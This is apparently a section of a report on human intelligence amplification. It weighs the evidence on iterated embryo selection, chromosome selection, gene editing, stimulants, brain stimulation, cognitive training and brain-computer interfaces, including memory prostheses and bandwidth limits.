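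The advertising ruling and the formula are compatible because selecting embryos by score can raise the average result over thousands of families and still often miss the most intelligent child in a given family. The average matters more for the singularity, and a gain of 7 points is far below strong amplification. Even a perfect score and a thousand embryos would give a gain of about 24 points. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that very large changes could follow if scientists learned to make sperm and eggs from stem cells.

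### Iterated selection and the epigenetic problem

There is room for much larger changes because nobody carries more than a fraction of the helpful variants. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect IQ equally, and at each one the helpful version is as common as the other. Everyone has two copies of each place, so a person's total is like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses. The average is 10,000 and the SD is about 71. A genome 10 SD above the average would have about 10,700 helpful variants, just over half of the 20,000 possible. Selection could in principle produce such a genome, which is too improbable to arise by chance.

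TsviBT uses a 10 SD increase in the polygenic score as a target. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ has a correlation of only about a third with IQ, so raising the score by 10 SD should raise IQ by a little over 3.3 SD, or about 50 points. The score's weak predictive power is therefore less of an obstacle than in ordinary embryo selection, as long as a laboratory can raise the score far enough.

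Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection before any child is born. In Shulman and Bostrom's version, a laboratory picks the highest-scoring embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, crosses these to make new embryos, and selects again. If each round gained 5.7 IQ points, six rounds would give about 34 points in three years, and nine would give about 51 in four and a half. Later rounds would probably gain less because the embryos would become more alike.

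They would also become more closely related, and inbreeding makes a child more likely to inherit the same harmful recessive variant from both parents, which is when it does damage. To avoid this, a project would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove such variants. With many donors, the children would share less DNA with the couple who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might deter parents.

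Cattle breeders already use polygenic scores to choose bulls at birth, and Karavani and colleagues attribute much of the breeders' success to shorter generations. But breeders can keep measuring the resulting animals and correct the score when it is wrong. A laboratory that ran nine rounds of selection without raising any children would rely on the same score throughout, so the score's errors would accumulate along with the gains.

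*Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes making human sperm and eggs from stem cells as the method's chief technical obstacle. Scientists cannot yet do this, and even if they could at the end of 2026, selection would take three years and the first children would be born a year later, so they would turn 20 in about 2050.

The main difficulty is getting the cell's epigenetic state right. This state consists of the chemical marks on the DNA and the way the DNA is packed, which together determine which genes are active. Two cells with the same DNA can differ in this state, which is why a skin cell does not behave like an egg. Sperm and eggs carry different marks on some genes, and an embryo needs both sets. A stem cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks will probably not become a healthy child. TsviBT calls this the main bottleneck for all genetic engineering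 before birth. Biologists do not fully know which state is right and do not yet have a reliable way to put a given cell into it.

Another proposal, iterated meiotic selection, would not use embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and produces cells with a single set. If a laboratory could make cells do this in a dish and keep them growing, it could select the best, fuse them and repeat. TsviBT estimates that this could produce a gain of more than 10 SD in a few months for very roughly $100,000. The estimate covers only the selection. Scientists would still have to induce meiosis in cells that they can keep growing, and the final cell would need the right epigenetic state.

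### Selecting whole chromosomes

Parents who choose an embryo have to take all of its chromosomes, so they may get an excellent chromosome 3 along with a poor chromosome 7. Chromosome selection would mean choosing each chromosome separately and assembling the best ones in one cell.

By a rough calculation, selecting individual chromosomes could raise IQ much more than selecting embryos. Variants that affect IQ are spread fairly evenly over the genome, so each chromosome contributes roughly in proportion to its length. Suppose a laboratory could take the better of each parent's two copies of all 22 ordinary chromosomes. The better of two copies is on average only 0.56 SD above the mean for that chromosome, but the laboratory would make 44 such choices, and the gains would add up to about 3.7 SD of the whole score. With a score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ, that is about 19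 IQ points from a single couple's chromosomes, compared with 5.7 from choosing the best of ten embryos. Choosing the best of ten copies for each of the 44 positions would require several donors and give a total gain of about 10 SD, or 50 points.

A laboratory would need to separate the chromosomes, identify them and move them into a cell intact. Because sequencing destroys the DNA it reads, the laboratory would have to work out what a chromosome carries from related cells. TsviBT suggests taking the chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilized eggs, which, unlike stem cells, already have the right epigenetic marks. If the marks survived the transfer, this method could avoid the main bottleneck, but there is no good basis for predicting when it might work.

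### Editing stem cells and embryos

Gene editing would change the variants directly, using tools such as CRISPR, which cuts or rewrites DNA at a chosen place. In the coin-toss example, gaining 50 points would take about 700 edits, each adding around 0.07 of a point. Real variants have unequal effects, so editing those with the largest effects first would take fewer edits.

Editing would also require knowing which variants affect intelligence. An association study often finds a stretch of DNA linked to higher IQ without showing which letter in it is responsible. Embryo selection doesn't require that knowledge, because the chosen embryo carries the whole stretch. An edit changes one place, and it won't affect IQ if the responsible letter is elsewhere in the stretch. A score that is good enough for ranking embryos may therefore be a poor guide to editing them.

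Editing an embryo directly leaves its natural epigenetic state largely in place, but there is little opportunity to correct mistakes. Some of its cells may receive an edit that others miss, and the few cells a clinic removes for testing may not represent the rest. Stem cells are easier to work with because a laboratory can edit them in batches, grow each batch, read its DNA and discard any batch with errors. The laboratory must then turn a stem cell into an embryo, sperm or egg, which brings back the problem of establishing the right epigenetic state.

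One workaround would be to edit the stem cells in a man's testes that produce sperm, and let them mature naturally. A commenter on *Methods for strong human germline engineering* objects that these cells are already a cancer risk because they keep dividing. To be useful, the edited cells would have to outgrow the healthy cells around them, and making them do that is close to making a cancer.

### Editing adult brains

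Adults could consent to treatment themselves and use the result without waiting two decades. TsviBT's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is 2 or 3 SD, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A treatment that came near that would count as strong amplification and be the best candidate for the fast biological loop that Pearce described.

The ceiling is a guess, and no patients have been treated. An editor has to cross a barrier that keeps most large molecules out of the brain and then reach billions of neurons, and any cells it misses will keep their old variants. Editors can also damage DNA, and nobody can grow an adult's neurons in a dish, discard the faulty ones and return the rest to the brain. A modest gain from the genes that remain active in adults is easier to believe than 45 points, but even that would require delivering hundreds of edits safely, probably in several doses if the immune system tolerated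 them.

### Biological dangers

Most variants affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders, but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Breeders caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens by selecting them for production and growth.

The danger depends heavily on how far the score moves. Suppose a genetic score for IQ correlates at 0.1 with the tendency to develop some disorder that affects 1 percent of people. Choosing the best of ten embryos moves the score by about 1.1 SD, which would raise the risk from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. Moving it by 10 SD would raise the risk to about 9 percent. A side effect that is barely detectable in today's embryo selection could therefore become common if the score were moved much further.

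A project could also select against the disorder, which would somewhat reduce the gain in IQ. TsviBT argues that designers could also make such children exceptionally healthy and sane. That is plausible for diseases with good polygenic scores, but such selection or editing would not protect against harms that nobody thought to measure or that are too rare to appear in the data.

Editing introduces errors, including cuts in the wrong place and lost or rearranged pieces of chromosome. Even a small error rate is serious when there are many edits. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of causing significant damage, 700 edits would have about a 50 percent chance of causing it at least once. Screening could catch most of these errors in stem cells, but not in an adult brain.

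The hardest danger to test for is that predictions may be wrong for genomes unlike those of anyone who has ever lived. An average child raised by 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which is rare but familiar, but would also have a genetic score 10 SD above the mean, which nobody has ever had. Researchers estimated the effect of each variant separately, in people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and then assumed that the effects add up. That assumption works well near the average but may fail when hundreds of variants push in the same direction, for example if many of them strengthen the same signal between neurons and the combination is too strong. The gain might then level off early, or the child might be ill.

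TsviBT would stop at about 7 SD above the mean in ability, arguing that going further adds unnecessary risk. But only about one person in a trillion would reach 7 SD naturally, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. A safer program would raise scores a little at a time and follow each group of children into adulthood before raising them again, which would make it very slow.

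## Drugs, brain stimulation and training

Adults can already try to improve their thinking with stimulant drugs, weak electric currents through the scalp and computerized memory exercises. Researchers have tested all three on healthy volunteers. On average, they help a little with some tasks, and none comes close to strong cognitive amplification.

Researchers usually express the benefit in standard deviations (SD) of the test score. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. A gain of 0.2 SD would be 3 points on an IQ scale. But most trials measure narrower skills, such as recalling a list of words, and people can improve at these without becoming more intelligent.

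### Stimulants and modafinil

The drugs that healthy people most often take to improve their thinking are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy. All three raise the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, chemical messengers that act in the front of the brain to help a person keep a goal in mind and work toward it. Methylphenidate blocks the molecular pumps that clear dopamine away after a neuron releases it. Dextroamphetamine also blocks these pumps and makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the pumps only weakly and affects several other messengers. Researchers don't know exactly how these effects would improve thinking.

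*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose of one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. The table shows the average gains in standard deviations (SD), with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

| Mental function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
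|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back a habitual response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating working memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |

Methylphenidate has the best record, but its effect on the ability to hold back a response is no longer statistically significant if any one of four studies is left out, though this does not prove that the effect is absent. Dextroamphetamine has the same average effect, but its results vary so much that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to an improvement of nearly 0.5 standard deviations. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their data do not rule one out. They also could not get usable figures from 22 other papers,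 many of which reported no effect, so the real averages may be lower.

Students take these drugs to pass exams, but laboratory tests only loosely resemble exams. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students four short texts to study for 35 minutes and an exam on them a day later. The average score out of 72 was 39.4 for those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, 40.9 for those who took it before the exam, and 37.8 for those who took only placebo. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers think the result should discourage students from taking the drug. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the 0.43 SD in the table.

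*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test of thinking. It gave 40 volunteers the knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit, from 10 or 12 items of different weights and values. Systematic search helps, because taking the items with the best ratio of value to weight often gives the wrong answer. Over four visits, each volunteer took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, without knowing which was which. The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. On the drugs, the average value they packed fell slightly, while their effort rose. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo.

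Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the value gained per move, and it fell with all three drugs. This measure falls whenever people make more moves and end up no better off, so the drop partly reflects the rise in effort. The volunteers' first full knapsacks are better evidence that their thinking got worse, because those filled on the drugs shared fewer items with the best solution. The drugs also reversed the volunteers' ranking on quality of effort, with people who were above average on placebo tending to fall below average and the weaker performers tending to rise.

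These drugs may owe some of their reputation to how they make people feel. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, methylphenidate improved volunteers' sense of well-being but not their test results, although many were already scoring near the maximum. There is better evidence that modafinil helps people who are short of sleep. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* describes 11 student pilots who stayed awake for 24 hours. Modafinil improved their vigilance at 2 and 4 a.m., mostly by restoring ability they had lost to tiredness, and some pilots consistently benefited more than others.

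### Stimulation through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a steady current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it may make them more likely to fire, which could help someone practicing a task at the time. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses pulses from a coil to induce currents strong enough to make neurons fire. Both affect fairly broad areas of the brain, unlike implanted electrodes.

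Random noise stimulation uses a current that fluctuates rapidly and irregularly. One explanation for its effects is stochastic resonance, in which a little added noise pushes a signal that is slightly too weak over the threshold at which a neuron responds. The noise would not help with a signal that already crosses the threshold.

*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) tested noise stimulation on 72 young adults who spent five days learning to solve new arithmetic problems, some by applying a rule and others by memorizing the answers. One group of 24 received stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that supports working memory. Another received it over a parietal area farther back, and the third received a sham treatment.

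Prefrontal stimulation made people faster at the rule-based problems. At the start, they were about half a second faster than the sham group, who took about three seconds. This lead seemed to shrink during the week, although the trend just missed statistical significance, so stimulation may have made people faster from the start without making them learn faster. Prefrontal stimulation had no reliable effect on memorized answers, and parietal stimulation had no significant effect on either kind of problem.

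Stimulation mainly helped people whose frontal and parietal areas were weakly coordinated before training. In the sham group, this weak coordination predicted slow learning. Stimulation may have harmed people in whom this coordination increased strongly during the week, but that finding rests on a complicated comparison among only 24 stimulated people and needs to be replicated. Stimulation also did not change the levels of the two brain chemicals that the researchers expected it to alter, so how it works remains unclear.

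*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in healthy adults. Adding real stimulation to training improved working memory by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) more than adding sham stimulation. The gain was 0.42 SD on tasks people had practiced and 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant, on tasks they had not. Wang and colleagues checked 40 sets of results for possible bias and rated only one as low risk.

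### Training and the problem of transfer

Brain training is based on the idea that many skills share a common resource. If reasoning, reading and arithmetic all draw on working memory, people who improve their working memory should get better at all three. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained one near transfer, and improvement on dissimilar tasks far transfer. Training would have to produce far transfer to raise general intelligence.

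*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies with 3,492 participants to compare two kinds of exercise. In span training, people repeat back a list after a short delay. In updating training, they follow a changing stream of items, for example by judging whether each letter matches the one three places earlier. Updating training raised scores on untrained span tasks by 0.18 SD, and scores outside working memory, including intelligence tests and school achievement, by 0.12 SD. Span training raised the corresponding scores by 0.05 and 0.01 SD, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the 0.12 SD gain is real and lasts, updating training would be worth about 2 IQ points.

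Cognitive training can improve performance on other tasks, but the improvement often does not last. *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging* reports on 180 older adults who trained in logical reasoning for four weeks. Afterward, 74 of them had improved on a different reasoning test, but only 19 still showed the improvement three months later. Results for everyday tasks are more encouraging. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults who had trained several control skills got better at remembering errands in a simulated week. This could help someone who has to take medicine on time, but it is far from the kind of improvement that would make someone a better geneticist.

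### Why the gains are small and uneven

Dopamine follows an inverted U. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, too little makes it hard to focus, and too much can bring impulsive behavior, paranoid thoughts and poorer mental control. A made-up scale shows what follows from this. Let performance be best at a dopamine level of 10 and fall with the square of the distance from it, and let one dose add 4 units:

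- Someone who starts at 4 moves to 8, and their shortfall drops from 36 to 4.
- Someone who starts at 8 moves to 12 and is no better off.
- Someone who starts at 10 moves to 14 and loses 16.

A double dose would take the first person to 12, which is no better than 8. So raising the dose soon stops helping, and a trial that includes all three people will show a modest average effect that describes none of them. People with ADHD tend to start low, which may be why stimulants help them more than others. The best dose also seems to differ between mental functions, so a dose that suits one function may be wrong for another.

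Some evidence suggests that people who start at a lower level gain more, but the findings are inconsistent. The knapsack and arithmetic experiments both fit this pattern. Sambeth and colleagues looked for it in 60 of their students, using a test of how many digits each could remember, and found no sign of it.

Another possible limit is a trade-off between focus and flexibility. *Enhancement stimulants* cites a proposal that stimulants may impair tasks that require adaptation and planning. However, *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment*, an earlier meta-analysis, found no change in planning or in the tendency to persist with a failing approach, and the effects on switching in Roberts and colleagues' table are close to zero. Bowman's volunteers did worse because their search became more random rather than more rigid. A general trade-off is plausible, but these tests have not shown one.

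### Side effects and dependence

Methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse, and an overdose can cause delirium, hallucinations, seizures and heart problems. Even the 20 mg that Sambeth and colleagues gave students raised heart rate and blood pressure relative to placebo. Modafinil is less toxic and people are less likely to abuse it, but it can cause headaches and nausea. *Sleep deprivation*, a review, reports no dependence with long-term use but also a potential for abuse. It also warns that sleep-deprived people who take modafinil repeatedly may become overconfident about how well they are thinking.

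Most of the trials tested a single dose, so they provide little evidence about long-term use by healthy people. Someone who takes a stimulant every day to keep up with classmates or colleagues faces a risk that nobody has measured well. Weak electrical currents applied to the scalp usually cause nothing worse than tingling or a headache, but magnetic pulses can trigger a seizure in rare cases.

### Small gains across a whole population

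A gain too small for one person to notice could still matter if millions of people had it, because a small shift in a bell curve has its largest proportional effect at the extremes. The table shows how many people would score above 145 and 160 compared with today. It assumes that users are a random sample and that everyone gains the same amount.

| Gain and share of people who receive it | Number above 145 | Number above 160 |
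|---|---|---|
| 3 points, everyone | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 points, 10 percent | 1.09 times | 1.13 times |
| 7.5 points, 10 percent | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 45 points, 1 percent | 4.7 times | 51 times |

*SRG 4* cites research in which differences in ability predicted later careers even among students in the top 1 percent for mathematics. Doubling the number of very high scorers might therefore noticeably speed up research. But current drugs are unlikely to produce that increase. If they mainly help people with low initial scores, they will raise the average but add almost no very high scorers.

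Public health has probably done more. A commenter on *SRG 4* estimated that falling lead exposure raised American teenagers' IQs by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and by little after that, because not much lead was left to remove. For much of the twentieth century, IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade, or 15 points over fifty years, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Only part of that rise may have been a real gain in intelligence. The gains also did not feed on themselves, since the rate did not keep climbing, and the trend may now be ending.

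A one-time gain speeds up research but does not make it keep accelerating. If everyone worked 5 percent faster, a program that would have taken 20 years would take about 19. Runaway progress would need a series of such gains. A stimulant cannot supply that series because its users soon reach the top of the inverted U, beyond which more stimulation makes performance worse.

### Are weak methods a step toward strong ones?

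Some supporters of strong amplification think it is a mistake to develop small enhancements first and build up to large ones. They argue that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 adds much more to what that person can contribute than raising it from 100 to 130, so a weak method would be worth the effort only if it were far easier to develop, which they doubt. They think the hard part is finding out which changes raise general intelligence at all, and that anyone who knew this could probably push the same method further. Embryo selection fits this description, unlike stimulants, because the polygenic score that gives a few points today could also guide iterated selection. Researchers might learn to adjust dopamine more finely without learning anything about how to build a better brain.

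Small effects also take large trials to detect. A simple trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gain, while a 45-point gain would be obvious in a handful of people. Volunteers get better at intelligence tests by taking them, which can hide a small effect or be mistaken for one.

The reply is that an adult treatment that worked even slightly could help the researchers who are developing stronger methods now, whereas an enhanced embryo would need two decades before it could join them. A weak method that convincingly worked might also attract money and talent to the field. If intelligence depends on many separate brain processes, small gains might also add up, so that ten treatments that each added 3 points by improving a different process could give 30 points together. Treatments that act on the same process, as the stimulants do, would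 not add up in this way.

The critics have a stronger case on the methods tested so far, because nobody has shown that any of them raises general intelligence by 3 points in healthy, rested adults. Their wider claim, that weak methods cannot lead to strong ones, is harder to judge, because it is true by definition if every weak method that can be extended counts as an early strong one. It is more useful to ask whether the effects of different kinds of treatment add up. A trial could test this by giving several hundred people a combination of treatments and as many others a placebo, then testing both groups months later on problems that neither had practiced.

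## Brain–computer interfaces for thinking and memory

Stimulant drugs and electric currents through the scalp act on large parts of the brain at once. A brain–computer interface (BCI) can be far more selective, because surgeons can place its electrodes next to individual neurons. A BCI may read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or do both.

Most of the brain implants now in company trials let a paralyzed person control a device, such as a computer cursor. Nearly all the well-known successes are of this kind, and controlling a device does not in itself make anyone a better thinker. A few experimental implants try to restore or boost a mental function, mainly memory. The most ambitious proposals would join brain tissue to other brain tissue, within one head or between two people.

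### How an implant reads and writes

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief spike of voltage that an electrode can detect from about a tenth of a millimeter away. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) sampled the voltage 30,000 times a second and used software to sort the spikes by shape, which roughly identifies the neuron that produced each one. In an implant that controls a device, a program called a decoder turns the spikes into a command. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when a person tries to move right and 5 times when they try to move left, and its neighbor does the opposite. If the first neuron fires 17 times a second and the second fires 8 times, the person is probably trying to move right. A real decoder combines signals from many neurons. It can work from a small sample of the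 neurons involved because their signals overlap, and users who see the cursor go the wrong way can correct it.

An implant writes to the brain by sending a pulse of current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Roeder and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories and contains millions of neurons. They used pulses a thousandth of a second long on up to 16 channels, with at most 20 pulses a second on each.

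Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, partly because an electrical pulse excites nearby cells indiscriminately, including some in unrelated circuits. A stimulator also has to produce a pattern that the rest of the brain can use, whereas a decoder only has to recognize one that the brain has already produced. If the stimulator gets a memory slightly wrong, the person has no visible sign of the error, as they would with a misplaced cursor. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that connected neurons regulate each other in both directions. Electrodes would not pass on that feedback, which may be important for learning.

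The brain can make up for some of this by learning what an unfamiliar signal means, as people with cochlear implants do. In Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder says that most interfaces have relied on the brain to work out how to handle their input, while his group tries to match what the brain is already doing. Vinge relied on the brain's flexibility when he suggested in 1993 that slow links might work without precisely chosen neurons. But for a fast link through the optic nerve, engineers would have to know the fine wiring of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a new path into the brain would be harder still, and suggested putting the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos.

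### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people think much faster than they can speak or type. If so, a direct link between brain and computer would let them communicate much faster. The argument depends on how much information a person's mind produces, which researchers measure in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

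Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. They counted only differences that affect the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random, so they don't reach the 47 bits per second that 10 random letters a second would carry.

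Finger speed does not seem to be the main limit on how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but turning should take much longer if finger speed were the main limit. Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards, which requires no skilled movement, has reached about 18 bits per second.

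Some activities are faster. Zheng and Meister list speech at 39 bits per second, averaged over 17 languages, and reading at 28 to 45. But they estimate only 13 bits per second for a spoken English presentation, assuming one bit per character, as they do for typing. The higher speech figure probably takes less account of how predictable language is. These differences in method matter when comparing the speed of an implant with that of speech, but they are small compared with the millionfold gap between the information rates of the senses and behavior.

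Neuralink measures the speed of its implant with a game in which the user selects squares on a grid. If 1,024 squares are equally likely, each correct choice conveys 10 bits. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits per second 133 days after surgery, with only 15 percent of the electrodes active. The implant has about 1,000 electrodes, so roughly 150 were enough to reach the typist's rate.

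Paradromics, a rival company, reports a much higher figure. *Think Fast* describes tests on sheep in which the company's implant read more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. Researchers played sequences of tones and used activity in the animals' hearing areas to work out which tones they had played. This is a fair measure of how much the device can read, but not of how quickly a sheep can make decisions, because the information came from the tones.

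The table puts these rates beside those of the visual system, including estimates from *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's internal activity.

| Channel | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Color-sensing cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | Zheng and Meister |
| One optic nerve | up to 100 million | Zheng and Meister |
| Output of the retina | 1 million | *The restless brain* |
| Proposed implant in the optic nerve | 1 million | Vinge |
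| Signal reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | *The restless brain* |
| Implant reading sounds from a sheep's brain | over 200 | Paradromics |
| Link that would greatly help stroke patients | 100 | Vinge |
| Speech | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| First Neuralink patient | 9.51 | ElonX |

Estimates for the optic nerve differ by a factor of 100, but even the lowest is 100,000 times the rate of typing. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says that a person connected directly to a computer could communicate no faster than by telephone. Zheng and Meister's figures suggest the same for healthy people, but someone who cannot speak or move would still gain a great deal from communicating at that speed.

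They inferred their estimate from behavior, so it does not settle how fast people think. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist and treats its size as an open empirical question, but doubts that it is thousands of times faster than behavior. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise control of many muscles, but the only decision is which face to turn. The spinal cord, practiced habits and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. Much of the brain's activity may therefore go into carrying out a few slow decisions, in which case an implant that read all of it would have few additional decisions to transmit.

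More electrodes would still help in some ways. Paradromics defends high data rates in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, and a decoder may well need thousands of noisy signals to recover 10 or 40 reliable bits. Better recordings reduce errors, and a good prediction of the next word saves the user from choosing it. But Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain when a person is reading, suppressing or merely considering it. The user has to confirm which words they mean, which takes another decision.

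A different defense accepts the limit of 10 bits per second. programjames (2026), in *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that experts use much of that capacity to turn intuitions into words or code. An AI model that could read those intuitions, perhaps through magnetic sensors worn at a desk, might write the description of an experiment and leave the expert to check it. This could save a lot of time, but at most the time experts now spend finding the words. Someone who spends three hours of a four-hour task on that would become at most four times faster. Nobody has yet read a research idea from a brain before it was put into words, so the forecast for 2028 looks very optimistic.

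### Memory prostheses

The most direct attempts to improve a mental function with an implant target the hippocampus, where an area called CA3 passes signals to another called CA1. Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded activity in both areas and built a mathematical model that uses the firing in CA3 to predict how CA1 fires when the brain successfully stores a memory. A stimulator can then deliver the predicted pattern to CA1, even when the brain would not have produced it.

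The group developed the method in rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) describe a task in which a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and then has to press the other. A pattern of stimulation delivered at the first press improved performance after delays of up to a minute. The same pattern had no effect if it arrived three seconds late, and scrambled versions sometimes made performance worse. The benefit therefore depended on both the pattern and its timing, so it is unlikely that the current helped just by making the rats more alert.

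*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first use in people. The volunteers had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) puts the improvement in short-term memory at 35 to 37 percent over baseline. This is a relative gain, so someone who had remembered 50 pictures out of 100 would remember about 68.

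Roeder and colleagues then tried to strengthen memory for a particular kind of content, testing 14 epilepsy patients with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They recorded activity in each patient's hippocampus during 150 trials and derived a fixed stimulation pattern for each category. In a later session they delivered these patterns while the patient looked at new pictures, and about 15 to 75 minutes afterward asked which ones looked familiar.

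The researchers had enough data to compare 67 combinations of patient and category. Stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved memory in 9 and worsened it in 5. Across all categories, three patients did significantly better with stimulation and four did worse. When the pattern came from the wrong category, such as the building pattern during a picture of a plant, memory improved in 7 combinations and worsened in 9. The matching patterns did somewhat better, but the similarity of the results suggests that they were not very specific to their categories, as Roeder and colleagues acknowledge.

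These numbers are weak evidence in either direction. Each patient saw only six or seven pictures per category with matching stimulation, so the experiment had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 67 comparisons would produce about three significant results by chance. The clearest pattern is that, among patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four with intact memory.

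A related study, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, reports benefits in people with a history of head impact or brain injury. Another group, led by the psychologist Michael Kahana, used a closed-loop device, which reads brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response. It sent pulses only when a model of the patient's brain predicted that memory was about to fail. Remaly reports in a news article that Kahana's group knew from earlier work that stimulation was likely to make memory worse when the brain was already working well.

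This resembles the problem with stimulants, which may help people with low baseline performance but do little for those near their best. A healthy brain may already store a picture about as well as its circuits allow, so a pattern imposed from outside is more likely to interfere. A way around this may exist, but the hippocampal experiments have not demonstrated one. They also tested memory only over minutes or hours, and remembering more pictures does not necessarily make a person better at reasoning. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes memory implants as still largely exploratory.

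### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. One was surgical risk, including infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A person with severe paralysis may accept those risks to type again, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large benefit. Safer surgery would weaken this objection but not remove it, because even a small risk is hard to justify for a benefit that nobody has shown. The benefit can also shrink after the operation. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's implant pulled out of his brain, and his speed fell until engineers changed the decoding software.

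Bostrom also argued that healthy people already have good connections to computers. By his estimate, the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. People can get most of the benefit of a computer by looking at a screen. The rates measured so far support his argument, since a healthy speaker conveys about four times as many bits per second as Arbaugh did at his best. An implant might still be more convenient, or save people the work of finding words, but neither is a strong reason for brain surgery.

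His third objection was that the bottleneck is inside the brain. Extra information would not help people think faster unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it, which includes almost the whole brain. A device that did all that would be a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull. Zheng and Meister's estimate strengthens the first half of this argument. They note that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as much information as a whole person's behavior, so the brain does not lack capacity. Nobody knows why it can apparently follow only one train of thought at a time, or how an electrode could change that. If it could follow a thousand, each at 10 bits per second, people would think at 10,000 bits per second.

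The second half goes too far, because an implant can be useful by improving just one weak link in the chain. A good memory prosthesis would help a researcher who kept forgetting what she had read, even if she reasoned no faster. The human trials give some support to this idea in people with damaged memories, but it remains unclear which link in healthy people is weak enough to be worth an operation.

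Finally, Bostrom argued that brains lack the standard formats that let computers exchange files. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so the pattern of firing that means "justice" in one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's.

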